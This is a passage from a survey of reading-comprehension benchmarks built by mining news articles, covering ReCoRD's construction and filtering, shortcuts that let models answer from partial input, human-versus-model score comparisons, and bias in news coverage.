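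*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test items, also examines how models succeed without the question. Models given the full question generally do much better on items they can also answer from the options alone. But they do slightly worse on items the toolkit flags as containing shortcuts than on other items. Much of the overlap between what models can answer with and without the question may therefore come from easy items or subject knowledge.

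A more direct solution is to withhold the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a study of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance if models reasoned before they received the options. Chandak and colleagues remove the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

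On difficult mathematics problems, multiple-choice grading scored 0.26 for agreement with a program that can verify the answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The checking method scored 0.97, even with a small model as the checker. Most of the errors in multiple-choice grading gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer without seeing the options. Clues in the wording are only one possible reason, since options also let a model eliminate wrong answers or check each one. The checking method works only if the question has a specific answer, so a question such as "Which of these statements is true?" would need rewriting.

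## Turning news articles into test items

Nobody has to write wrong options for a cloze query mined from news, because the other names in the article can serve as wrong options. News also provides both parts of a reading test, which are a passage and a separate statement that fits the passage without just repeating it. The opening paragraphs of a news story usually summarize it, later paragraphs add details and consequences, and editors at CNN and the Daily Mail add bullet-point highlights. Other reporters often cover the same event within days. A program can therefore take the passage from one of these places and the query from another, and the main mined datasets differ mostly in which two they use.

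### Blanking a name in a bullet point

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, by a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, uses each news article as a passage and its bullet points as queries. The team collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Their program removed one name at a time, so a bullet point with three names could produce three queries. It dropped very long articles and any query whose answer did not occur in the article, which left about 1.4 million queries. An earlier hand-made dataset, MCTest, had about 2,000 questions. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the new method as a turning point for the field.

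The program first had to work out which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson", and then replaced the names with shuffled codes. In the Clarkson item, the query became "producer X will not press charges against ent212". The article mentions a producer "allegedly struck by ent212" and later gives that producer's code, ent193 (Oisin Tymon). A model has to connect the two mentions, and knowing about the incident doesn't help.

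The codes caused some errors. One article calls the same woman both Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge, and the program gave her two codes, so a model that chose the right woman under the wrong code was marked wrong. In another query, the missing name is the place where a car bomb went off. With the names hidden, a reader can't tell whether the answer is a city or a province, because either would make sense.

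Many queries were also easy to answer by matching words. One query reads "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", while the article describes Hanks as "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". A simple rule that aligned the query with the words around each name scored 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the Daily Mail. The team's best neural networks scored 63.8% and 69.0%. A year later, in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% and 76.6% with simple systems, which they judged close to the highest scores possible.

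### Two articles about one event

Bullet points often reuse an article's wording because they summarize it. *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by taking the passage and the query from two separate articles in Gigaword, the news archive JOCI also used.

The program takes the first sentence of a news article, since that sentence tends to name prominent people whom other reporters also wrote about. It deletes one person's name together with any description, so "Apple founder Steve Jobs" is removed in full, and the remaining sentence becomes the query. For the passage, it searches for another article that contains the deleted name and appeared within two weeks of the first, and it rejects articles with a sentence that closely resembles the query. The answer options are the people named in the passage but not in the query, and the program keeps only items with two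 to five options.

In one query, the Tottenham manager, Juande Ramos, may let X leave "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy". In the passage, a report on a Tottenham match, Dimitar Berbatov insists he is happy at the club but admits that rumors of a move have affected his play. The options are Berbatov and his teammate Robbie Keane. A reader can connect the rumors with a possible departure, but a football fan who knows that Berbatov is Bulgarian doesn't need the passage. Onishi and colleagues kept the real names, so outside knowledge can help.

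The researchers also removed easy items. Choosing the person whom the passage mentions most often gave the right answer 61% of the time, against 32% for guessing. The researchers deleted just enough items to bring this method and three others down to about the level of guessing, while keeping as many items as possible. This still removed 49.9% of the questions. Deleting every item the first method got right would have left a new clue of the kind Gururangan and colleagues warn about, since the person mentioned most often would never have been the answer.

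Two people scored 84% on a sample of 100 items, while the best model scored 65% on the test set. Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to mistakes by the programs that identified names and parsed sentences.

### How ReCoRD's program builds an item

ReCoRD, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2018, takes both passage and query from one article but uses the bullet points differently, including them in the passage and taking the query from a later paragraph.

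The researchers started with 170,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They took 148,000 from the 2015 dataset, which anyone can download with a public script. They worried that this public access would make cheating easy, so they collected the other 22,000 from the two websites for the test and development sets (a development set is for checking a model while building it). About 70% of the items in those two sets come from the new articles and the other 30% from the public ones, so the precaution against contamination was only partial.

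The program splits each article in two. The first few paragraphs and the bullet points form the passage. The opening must have at least 100 tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks, and at least four different named entities, such as people, places, organizations or songs. The program then breaks the rest of the article into sentences and keeps those that meet five conditions:

1. The sentence has at least ten tokens, since longer sentences contain more information that a reader might infer from the passage.
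2. It is not a question.
3. It shares no sequence of three words with the passage, which makes it less likely to be a paraphrase.
4. It contains at least one name that the program can remove.
5. Every name in it refers to something that the passage also mentions, so the sentence stays on topic and the answer is in the passage.

The program replaces one name with X to make the query. Every way the passage refers to that person or thing counts as a reference answer, so both "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan" can be correct. If a sentence contains two names, the program can make two queries from it.

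This produced 770,000 candidates. Zhang and colleagues filtered these by machine, using the Stochastic Answer Network (SAN), a leading reading model at the time. They divided the candidates into five parts and tested SAN on each part after training it only on the other four. SAN answered 68% of the candidates correctly, and the researchers discarded those.

Crowdworkers then filtered the items by reading each passage and clicking on the name that best fitted the gap. If a worker's choice differed from the reference answer, the item was discarded. Workers could only remove an item, not correct its answer, whereas in SNLI a majority of workers could overrule the original label. Workers matched the reference answer on about half the items. For the development and test sets, a second worker also had to match it.

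| Stage | Items left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the program | 770,000 | 100% |
| After removing items that SAN answered correctly | 244,000 | 32% |
| After removing items that the first worker missed | 122,000 | 16% |
| Final dataset | 120,730 | 16% |

The final dataset has 100,730 training items and 10,000 items each in the development and test sets. A typical passage has about 170 tokens and 18 names. Nobody wrote queries specifically for the dataset, but 2,257 crowdworkers helped decide which ones to keep.

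### From the lawsuit to "Taurus"

The Led Zeppelin item illustrates the procedure. Its passage begins with the article's opening, which reports that the estate of the musician Randy California has sued the members of Led Zeppelin, alleging that they took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a song by California's band Spirit. One bullet point adds that the suit claims similarities between two songs.

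A later sentence in the article quotes the suit's claim that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to "significant portions" of "Taurus". The sentence is long enough, it isn't a question, and the passage mentions both songs, so the program removes "Taurus" from the sentence to make the query.

Taken literally, the third condition would have excluded the sentence in this example, because "Stairway to Heaven" is a three-word sequence that occurs in both the passage and the query. The program presumably treats a title as one unit or ignores names when it checks for overlap.

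The passage doesn't describe how the songs sound, so Zhang and colleagues expect readers to infer from the alleged copying that the songs sound similar.

A reader could also choose "Taurus" more easily by elimination, without thinking about what a copying dispute implies. The missing name must belong to something with portions that can sound like a song, which suggests another song. The passage names only two songs, and the query already contains one of them. The item permits the reasoning its builders describe, but a correct answer does not prove that a model used it.

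### The task and the knowledge it needs

Zhang and colleagues base the task on a definition from 1959 by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He held that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide range of immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. Listing all such consequences would be impractical, so ReCoRD asks a model to choose the likeliest of several completed statements:

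answer = the name e in E that maximizes P(Q(e) | p, M)

Here p is the passage, E is the set of names marked in it, and Q(e) is the query with e in the gap. P is the probability that the model M assigns to the completed statement, given the passage. In the lawsuit item, the model compares the statement ending in "Taurus" with the same statement ending in "Spirit", "Jimmy Page" and the other marked names.

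The formula describes the most likely statement, but the reference answer is whatever the journalist wrote, which is usually but not always the same. For example, one passage about "ambiverts", people who are partly introverted and partly outgoing, mentions two experts on them, Vanessa Van Edwards and Adam Grant. The query is to identify which of them gave ambiverts some advice. The reference answer is Grant, but nothing in the passage makes him a more likely answer than Van Edwards.

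To find out what the items require, Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 of them by hand.

| What a reader needs | Items |
|---|---|
| Common sense, often with several sentences | 75 |
| A partial clue, such as an overlapping word | 10 |
| Information from several sentences | 6 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too little information | 6 |

They then sorted the 75 common-sense items by the kind of knowledge required, with some items requiring more than one kind. About half (49.3%) required knowledge of what things are typically like, 32% of cause and effect, and 28% of how people feel or think. In one cause-and-effect item, a man steals the keys to a Porsche and films himself boasting about it, and the reader has to infer whom a court jailed for four years. In an item about feelings, a footballer calls his move to Inter Milan a rare opportunity, and the reader has to infer who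 said he was happy with his decision.

With only 100 items, the margin of error on the 75% is between eight and nine points either way. The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty, because the builders assigned them themselves, and an item where common sense helps may not require it. For example, one query about a tennis match says that Daniela Hantuchova was winning "before X hit her stride". The builders count it as common sense, but the passage is about a match between two players and the query already names one of them, so elimination may be enough to identify X.

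### Scores from 2018 to 2022

ReCoRD uses two scores. Exact match counts an answer only if it is the same as one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and words like "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that are also in the model's. If the only reference answer is "Led Zeppelin" and a model answers "Zeppelin", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Because most answers are short names, the two scores are usually close.

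In 2018, people scored 91.7 F1 on the test set. The best model, DocQA, scored 46.7 with ELMo, a component already trained on a large amount of text, and 39.8 without it. SAN, retrained on the surviving items, scored 40.7. A language model not trained on the task scored 18.2, slightly below random guessing at 19.1. The filters had widened the gap between people and models by removing items that a model could answer and items that people could not.

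Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) included ReCoRD as one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection for comparing language models. They chose from about 30 proposals, looking for tasks that were beyond existing systems but that most college-educated English speakers could do. The gap between systems and people on ReCoRD had narrowed by then. Their version of BERT scored 72.0 F1, and the best result they could find elsewhere was 74.8.

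| Date | Model | F1 on ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 46.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT | 72.0 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 94.5 |
| October 2022 | Turing NLR v5 | 96.4 |
| For comparison | People | 91.7 |

Models passed the human score within about a year of ReCoRD's release. In October 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported that Google's T5 had beaten people "by a large margin" on SuperGLUE's two reading tasks, ReCoRD and MultiRC. T5 was still just short of the human average on SuperGLUE as a whole. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that average at the end of 2020, scoring 89.9 to the human 89.8, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). The 94.5 in the table, listed in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), is the score of several DeBERTa models combined. The 96.4 is the highest of the leading ReCoRD scores that Zhong,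 Ding and colleagues copied from the SuperGLUE leaderboard on October 8, 2022, for *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022).

These models had trained on ReCoRD's own training items, but later results show that models can score high without doing so. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested a DeBERTa model with 1.4 billion parameters on ReCoRD without training it on the task or showing it worked examples. The model scored 87.1, whereas the 2018 language model, which also hadn't been trained on the task, did no better than chance.

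Scores above the human score of 91.7 do not prove that models read better than people. The T5 researchers suspected that the scoring favors machines. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) suggest that ReCoRD's crowdworkers may have made less effort because they earned only about $3.60 an hour, compared with $23.75 for the people who set the human score on several other SuperGLUE tasks. Their complaint that people often answered only a small sample of the test does not apply to ReCoRD, because Zhang and colleagues collected a new human answer for every test item.

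Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem than pay. When Zhang and colleagues examined the items that people got wrong, they found many in which two names fitted equally well. By exact match, people missed 8.7% of the test items and Turing NLR v5 missed 4.1%, so the model was right and the human answer wrong on at least 4.6% of the items. On an item like the one about ambiverts, careful reading can't produce the reference answer, so a model that gives that answer is guessing, relying on habits of news writing, or using information from outside the passage.

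The official record mostly ends in 2022. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, describes the collection as effectively retired and notes that the developers of leading models don't submit them to its leaderboard. Researchers still cite ReCoRD, for example in *StructZO* (October 2026), a paper on training models with less memory. But models were already above the human score on ReCoRD in 2019, so it can't distinguish between the strongest models of late 2026.

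### News articles with questions written by people

A dataset can use news articles without mining its questions from them. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) downloaded 12,744 CNN articles with the same script that ReCoRD's builders used, and paid crowdworkers to write 119,633 questions about them.

The researchers divided the work among three groups. The first group saw only an article's headline and bullet points, and wrote questions about what they wanted to know. The second group read the whole article and highlighted the answer, or reported that there wasn't one. When members of the second group disagreed, a third group chose between their answers. The researchers kept the article from the question writers so that they would ask out of curiosity instead of rewording a sentence in front of them. They also rejected questions that reused too many words from the bullet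 points.

This seems to have worked. Trischler and colleagues tested a simple program that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question. It found the sentence containing the answer 79.4% of the time on SQuAD, whose crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but only 35.4% of the time on NewsQA. NewsQA's CNN articles are longer than those paragraphs, which makes the search harder, but the program still did much better on SQuAD when the researchers joined its paragraphs into texts of similar length.

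NewsQA also contains questions that a mining program would never produce. Crowdworkers agreed that the article had no answer for 9.5% of NewsQA's questions, whereas the programs behind the mined datasets keep only queries with an answer in the passage. Those programs also remove only names, while an answer in NewsQA can be a date, a number or a whole clause.

| Dataset | Passage | Query or question |
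|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | A whole article | A bullet point with a name removed |
| Who-did-What | A whole article | The first sentence of another article, with a person removed |
| ReCoRD | The opening of an article and its bullet points | A later sentence from the article, with a name removed |
| NewsQA | A whole article | A question by a crowdworker who saw the headline and bullet points |

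Neither NewsQA's text nor ReCoRD's was elicited, since CNN's journalists wrote both for their readers. But people wrote NewsQA's questions on request, and their instructions included examples of good and bad questions, which may have influenced the wording as examples did in other datasets. Using news as the source therefore doesn't remove elicitation bias if people still write the questions on request. ReCoRD's crowdworkers only answered queries, so their habits could affect which items stayed in the dataset but not how those items were worded.

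## Whether mined items avoid elicitation bias

ReCoRD's paper does not spell out why mining should reduce elicitation bias, but it seems to rely on an argument like this:

1. Nobody wrote the text of a mined item for the test.
2. Clues to the answer come from people writing for the test.
3. Mined items therefore contain no such clues.

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues repeat the claim that automatic mining minimizes human bias, and infer from it that most of ReCoRD's items need deep common sense. That wouldn't follow even if the claim were true, because an item can be free of anyone's writing habits and still be easy.

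The first premise is nearly true. Journalists write for readers, although an editor who has to reduce a story to a few short bullet points is also writing to a set format. The second premise is much weaker, because any regular link between the answer and a feature of the text can serve as a clue, and news has such regularities. For example, a story tends to keep naming its main character. The program that cuts up the text can add further clues.

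### Answering with half of the item

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested the second premise by training models on mined items after replacing either the query or the passage. They replaced the query with one from another item, keeping the original passage and answer. When they replaced the passage, they used random words with the possible answers scattered among them.

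They used CNN, Who-did-What and the Children's Book Test, in which a model reads 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and picks one of ten words to fill a gap in the 21st. These are the scores of their stronger model, the Gated Attention Reader:

| Dataset | Guessing | Query only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | about 4% | 25.6% | 38.3% | 77.8% |
| Who-did-What | 32% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.0% |
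| Children's books, missing names | 10% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 74.9% |
| Children's books, missing nouns | 10% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 70.7% |

Given only the passage or only the query, the model beat guessing on every dataset. On Who-did-What, the passage alone accounted for 20 points of the full model's 35-point lead over guessing, or 58%. For predicting missing nouns in children's books, the query alone accounted for 72% of the lead. The corresponding share is about 63% on SNLI, whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote, so mined items can be just as easy to answer from partial input.

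However, the two kinds of partial score mean different things. A reader can often guess a missing noun from the rest of its sentence, which takes knowledge of language. A high query-only score therefore shows that the item doesn't test reading of the passage, but it isn't evidence of a bad habit in the writer. A smaller model in the same study restored missing verbs and prepositions slightly more often without the passage than with it.

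Success with the passage alone is harder to excuse, because nothing in a passage should reveal which of its names an unseen query is about. Given only the passage, a trained model found the right person in Who-did-What 52.2% of the time, even though the dataset's builders had filtered out easy items. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model memorized facts about particular people, since Who-did-What keeps real names. They see this as a reason to hide names, as CNN's builders did, and they judge CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze datasets they tested.

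SQuAD, whose questions people wrote on request, did best on this check. A model scored 79.1 F1 with the whole item, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. The format partly explains the low partial scores, because the answer can be any stretch of the passage and blind guessing gets almost nothing. SQuAD has a different weakness in that its questions share many words with the sentences that answer them. But its low partial scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that writing items on request produces clues and mining avoids them.

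Kaushik and Lipton offer a plausible reason why flaws in mined datasets go unnoticed. A program can produce a cloze dataset, and dozens of studies can use it, without anyone spending much time looking at the items.

### A hundred CNN items checked by hand

Chen and colleagues drew 100 items at random from the CNN development set, sorted them by what a reader needs to answer them, and checked which ones their neural network got right.

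| What the item requires | Items | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing would help, because the program confused who is who | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 1 |

The network did well on the first three groups, which make up 73 of the 100 items, and only two items required more than one sentence. In one of the exact matches, the bullet point and the article both quote an expert who says it is clear that one group "is leaning toward" another. Reusing an article's words is a natural way to summarize it, so the editor left this clue without being asked to.

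Results from a much simpler system confirm how useful such matches are. It compared the names in the passage using eight kinds of evidence, such as how often each name appears, and scored 67.9% on CNN's test set and 67.1% on the development set. The development score fell to 60.5% when the researchers removed the comparison of words next to the gap with words next to each name, and to 63.7% when they removed the count of mentions. Removing any other single kind of evidence lowered the score less. Journalists create the clue in the count of mentions by writing stories about somebody.

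Chen and colleagues think people could not confidently answer the remaining 25 items. Eight of these result from program errors. In one, the program gave several codes to a group that the article calls by more than one name. In others, hiding the names removed information that a reader would need. Because the sample had only 100 items, the true share that people could not confidently answer could be from about 17% to 34%.

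### Pairing and writing on the same budget

CNN and SQuAD differ in topic, format and length as well as in how they were built, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of mining. The best evidence on that effect comes from Vania and colleagues, who compared datasets with the same task, source text and budget. They spent $1,791 on each news dataset and $1,445 on each Wikipedia dataset, and set pay at about $15 an hour.

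In the written version, crowdworkers received a sentence and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, at 40 cents per hypothesis for news and 30 cents for Wikipedia. In the paired version, a program found both sentences and a crowdworker only chose the label, for 17.5 or 15 cents. The program worked in three steps:

1. It represented every sentence as a list of 300 numbers based on its words, picked sentences at random, and retrieved up to 1,000 similar sentences for each.
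2. It ranked the resulting pairs by features such as how many words, names and noun phrases they shared, and whether two news sentences came from the same month.
3. It kept the top-ranked pairs. The researchers had tuned the weight of each feature so that these would divide about evenly among entailment, neutral and contradiction.

Crowd workers still influenced the third step indirectly. Nobody had labelled the pairs yet, so to judge whether the labels were balanced, the researchers used predictions from a model trained on three crowd-written datasets, SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI.

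Pairing removed the familiar clues. In the written news items, the words most strongly associated with contradiction were "never", "no" and "any". In the paired ones, they were "points" and "we", and the associations were weaker.

A stronger piece of evidence comes from a model that learned only from MultiNLI hypotheses, which other crowdworkers had written for a different dataset. Without seeing any premises, it scored as follows:

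| Test items | Most common label | Model trained on MultiNLI hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 38.1% | 46.5% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 35.5% | 50.4% |
| Paired, news | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Paired, Wikipedia | 45.0% | 38.4% |

Patterns learned from one group of crowdworkers' sentences helped predict the labels of another group's sentences, but did not help with sentences that nobody had written for a dataset. This supports part of the second premise, since some clues to the labels come from asking people to write sentences. The researchers caution that their datasets are small and that poor data can also cause low hypothesis-only scores.

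The paired items do contain one clue, the overlap in words between entailed sentences. The program largely causes this overlap because it searches for similar sentences and so finds many that are almost identical. In one entailed pair, both sentences report that GrandMet owns Burger King and Pillsbury, and they differ only in that one calls Pillsbury a "frozen foods manufacturer" and the other calls it a "food group".

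Overlap doesn't show up in either sentence alone, so it is the kind of clue that partial-input baselines miss, as Feng and colleagues showed.

Vania and colleagues tried a third method, which paired English Wikipedia sentences with similar sentences in five other languages. A translation program turned the foreign sentences into English, and crowdworkers labelled the pairs. The translation introduced errors. In one pair, a man abducts "her" on the way to school in the original and "him" in the translation.

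Training on the paired data also prepared models no better for other tasks than training on the written data. Vania and colleagues gave two models extra training on each dataset before training them on five small SuperGLUE tasks. RoBERTa averaged 77.9 without the extra training. The written news data raised that average by 0.3 points, and the written Wikipedia data lowered it by 0.5. The paired data lowered it by 3.9 points for news and 5.3 for Wikipedia, though most of the Wikipedia drop came from a single task. All the datasets raised the older BERT's average by 0.5 to 0.9 points, with no clear difference between written and paired data.

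The researchers call their results negative and conclude that crowd writing is still the best known way to collect this kind of data. They base this conclusion mainly on how well the data works for training, where a few giveaway words may do little harm. The paired sentences work somewhat better as test items because they lack the crowdworkers' habits, but a model can exploit word overlap just as easily. Five crowdworkers also failed to reach a majority slightly more often on the paired news items (15.8%) than on the written ones (13.1%).

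### Clues in ReCoRD

Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a model does on ReCoRD with only the query or only the passage, although they cite Kaushik and Lipton, who had urged dataset builders to publish such scores. One hint is that a random guess is right 18.55% of the time, even though a test passage has about 17 marked names. If only one of those were correct, guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, so the correct answer must account for roughly three of the 17. Queries therefore tend to be about people or things that the passage mentions repeatedly.

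For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues later tested a minimal baseline that chooses the name sharing the most words with the other names on the list. This rule favors someone who appears as both "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan". It ignores the query and the rest of the passage, but it was right 32.5% of the time, 14 points more than guessing. It also beat the Attention Sum Reader, one of the trained reading models in the original ReCoRD paper, which scored 29.8%.

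ReCoRD does have a clue that works without reading, and neither filter removed it. The best model in the 2018 paper scored 45.4%, 27 points above guessing, and the rule reproduces just over half of that lead. The rule does not account for a large part of what later models achieved, since BERT scored 71.3% in the same comparison.

The program left other clues in the wording. In one query, photographs "caught X-Sibai walking", because the software that finds names had recognized only part of a surname. A reader can look for a name that goes with "Sibai" without using common sense. Zhang and colleagues say that errors like this account for some of the items they classed as solvable from a partial clue.

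RuCoS, a set of cloze queries modelled on ReCoRD and taken from Russian news, offers evidence in favor of mining. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) searched it for simple shortcuts. Their rules, based on the names in the query and how often each name appeared in the passage, scored 0.26 F1, against 0.25 for random choice.

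The same researchers had more success with MuSeRC, for which crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers. Rules based on an answer's length and the words it shares with the text scored 0.67 F1, compared with 0.48 for random choice. Answers longer than 11 words were usually correct, and those shorter than four words were usually wrong. This pattern looks typical of people who have to invent wrong answers.

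The argument for mining predicts this contrast, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. Iazykova and colleagues found their rules by reading through the data, so when the rules fail, it shows only that the researchers didn't notice a shortcut. A trained model might still find one, as happened with Who-did-What.

### How the filters widen the gap between people and models

ReCoRD takes its queries from news articles instead of asking people to write them, but its builders kept only the queries that their reading model, SAN, got wrong and a crowdworker got right. Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they favor people over the model.

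Suppose people and a model each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 490 | 210 |
| **People wrong** | 210 | 90 |

People and the model are equally accurate on the full set. The machine filter removes the 700 items the model got right (left column), including the 210 that people got wrong. The human filter then removes the 90 items that both got wrong, which leaves only the 210 items that people got right and the model got wrong.

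If the builders reused the old answers, people would score 100% on the final test and the model 0%. In practice, they test new people and retrain the model. If the new people then get 90% of the remaining items right and the model gets 40%, the published gap is 50 points, even though people and the model did equally well on the original items.

SAN correctly answered about 526,000 of ReCoRD's 770,000 candidates, or 68%. Crowdworkers matched the reference answer on 122,000 of the rest. They weren't asked about the 526,000 SAN got right, but even if they had answered all of those correctly, their total would be 648,000, or 84%. By this rough estimate from ReCoRD's own figures, people could have led SAN by at most 16 points on the unfiltered candidates. On the finished test set, they led by more than 51 points, with an exact match score of 91.3% against SAN's 39.8%.

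The filters account for only part of the difference, because SAN also had far fewer items to learn from the second time, and they were harder. Removing the candidates that crowdworkers missed was also reasonable, since many of them probably had no clear answer. But the 51-point gap was measured on items that the builders had selected because people succeed on them and a model fails, so it can't be used to estimate how much better people are at understanding news.

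The human score of 91.3% has the same limitation. Crowdworkers matched the reference answer on about half of the items that reached them. For the development and test sets, the builders took about 22,000 items that one worker had matched, and a second worker matched about 20,000 of those, or 91%. A third worker then produced the official human score, also 91%, so nearly all the improvement in agreement came from the first check. This is probably because the crowdworkers received a mix of items that most readers answer as expected and items that hardly anyone does, and the first check removed most of the latter.

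Some ambiguous items get through by chance. If two names fit a gap equally well, a worker picks the journalist's choice half the time, and two workers in a row do so a quarter of the time. About 25 of 100 such items would reach the test set, and the third worker would miss about half of those. The instructions allowed crowdworkers to guess when the answer wasn't obvious, provided that they reported it.

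The builders also used the reference answers to screen workers, blocking the 51 of 2,257 who matched them less than 20% of the time. This is a reasonable defense against careless clicking, but it means that the builders judged both the items and the people by agreement with whichever name a program had removed from a journalist's text.

Machine filtering also affects comparisons between models. In the example above, suppose a second model is also right on 700 of the 1,000 items, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It would get about 70% of the surviving items right, 30 points more than the first model's new score, even though the two models did equally well on the original set. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards models for being different from the one used as a filter, and that a filter can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model has already mastered them.

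Zhang and colleagues argue that this didn't happen with ReCoRD, because other models did about as badly as SAN on the surviving items, with QANet scoring 36.5% and DocQA 38.5%. This is somewhat reassuring, but SAN and DocQA share many components and may fail on the same items. BERT, which has a different design and was trained on much more text, scored over 70% within seven months. Most of that rise is probably real progress, since BERT also raised scores on many unfiltered tests, but the published scores can't show how much of it came from making different mistakes from SAN.

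### What mining removes and what replaces it

Mining removes the clues people leave when they write a sentence to fit a label. A journalist doesn't add "not" to make a statement false or copy the pattern of a worked example. Mined queries also don't contain the stereotyped details that crowdworkers add when they have to make something up. But Bowman and Dahl point out that even on tests built from existing text, a model can gain points by reproducing social prejudices, because the people who wrote that text had them.

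Mined items contain other clues that programs can exploit. News articles mention their main characters repeatedly, so a program can do well by counting names. Summaries repeat wording from the text they summarize, and programs that search for related sentences find ones with the same words. ReCoRD's rule against shared three-word sequences removes much of this repeated wording, but it doesn't stop a program from counting names.

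Mining also narrows the range of content, but because of the program's rules rather than what occurs to a crowdworker. In ReCoRD, for example, the answer to each of the 120,730 queries is a name that appears in the passage.

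## Whether mining news reduces reporting bias

Mining news can only collect what journalists have published. It could still reduce reporting bias if news described the world more evenly than other text does, or if the benchmark items required knowledge that readers need to understand a story but journalists never state. The first possibility is easier to check because researchers have compared news coverage with official records.

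### Which events newspapers cover

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths in the US in 2023 with articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covers 15 causes, which account for about three quarters of American deaths. For each cause, the researchers compared its share of the articles with its share of the deaths:

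representation = share of articles / share of deaths

A ratio of 1 means that a cause's share of the articles equals its share of the deaths. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths but accounted for 2.8% of the New York Times articles, a ratio of about 0.1. Accidents, with 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of the articles, have a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year.

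Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*, the code behind the comparison, includes some of the raw counts. Dividing the number of articles by the number of deaths gives a rough estimate of mentions per occurrence, the factor that reporting bias distorts.

| Cause | US deaths in 2023 | New York Times articles | Articles per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 680,981 | 436 | 0.6 |
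| Cancer | 613,352 | 625 | 1.0 |
| Accidents | 181,146 | 1,489 | 8.2 |
| Stroke | 162,639 | 119 | 0.7 |
| Chronic lung disease | 145,357 | 212 | 1.5 |

The newspaper published about 13 times as many articles per accidental death as per death from heart disease. These counts include only articles that use the relevant words several times. If a single mention is enough, the ratio rises to 19.

The most extreme figures are less reliable. Acisu's (2025) methodology document, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, lists the search terms. "Killing" and "execution" count towards homicide, so some articles about wars probably do too. The terrorism articles include those about attacks abroad, presumably with many in 2023 about Hamas's attack on Israel, but the 16 deaths are only those in the US. The figure of 18,000 therefore compares coverage of terrorism worldwide with deaths in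 the US. The low figures for heart disease and stroke don't have this problem.

ReCoRD's articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are not among the three outlets. But those three differ in politics and still cover much the same causes of death, and Acisu got similar results from more than 200 US news sources. The pattern also appears in an earlier comparison, which, according to Public Health Post's *Death Watch*, covered the New York Times and the Guardian from 1999 to 2016. The World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) reports that suicide, homicide and terrorism made up more than two thirds of that coverage but less than 3% of US deaths.

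News coverage also depends on where something happens. For *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) collected almost 55,000 German articles from 2000 to 2024 about landslides in other countries. They grouped articles about the same country into "news events", starting a new one after five or more days without an article. They compared the 4,567 events with EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and with a World Bank model that predicts how often landslides occur.

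| Region | German news events | EM-DAT | World Bank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35.9% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Asia | 31.8% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Africa | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Global North (all developed countries) | 45.6% | 13.9% | 24.4% |

Europe's share of the news is more than four times its share in either EM-DAT or the World Bank model. EM-DAT leaves out minor landslides, such as one that only blocks an Alpine road, while German newspapers often report them. The World Bank model covers landslides of all sizes, but it predicts them rather than recording what happened. The two sources have different weaknesses and still agree closely about Europe, so the news probably does overrepresent it.

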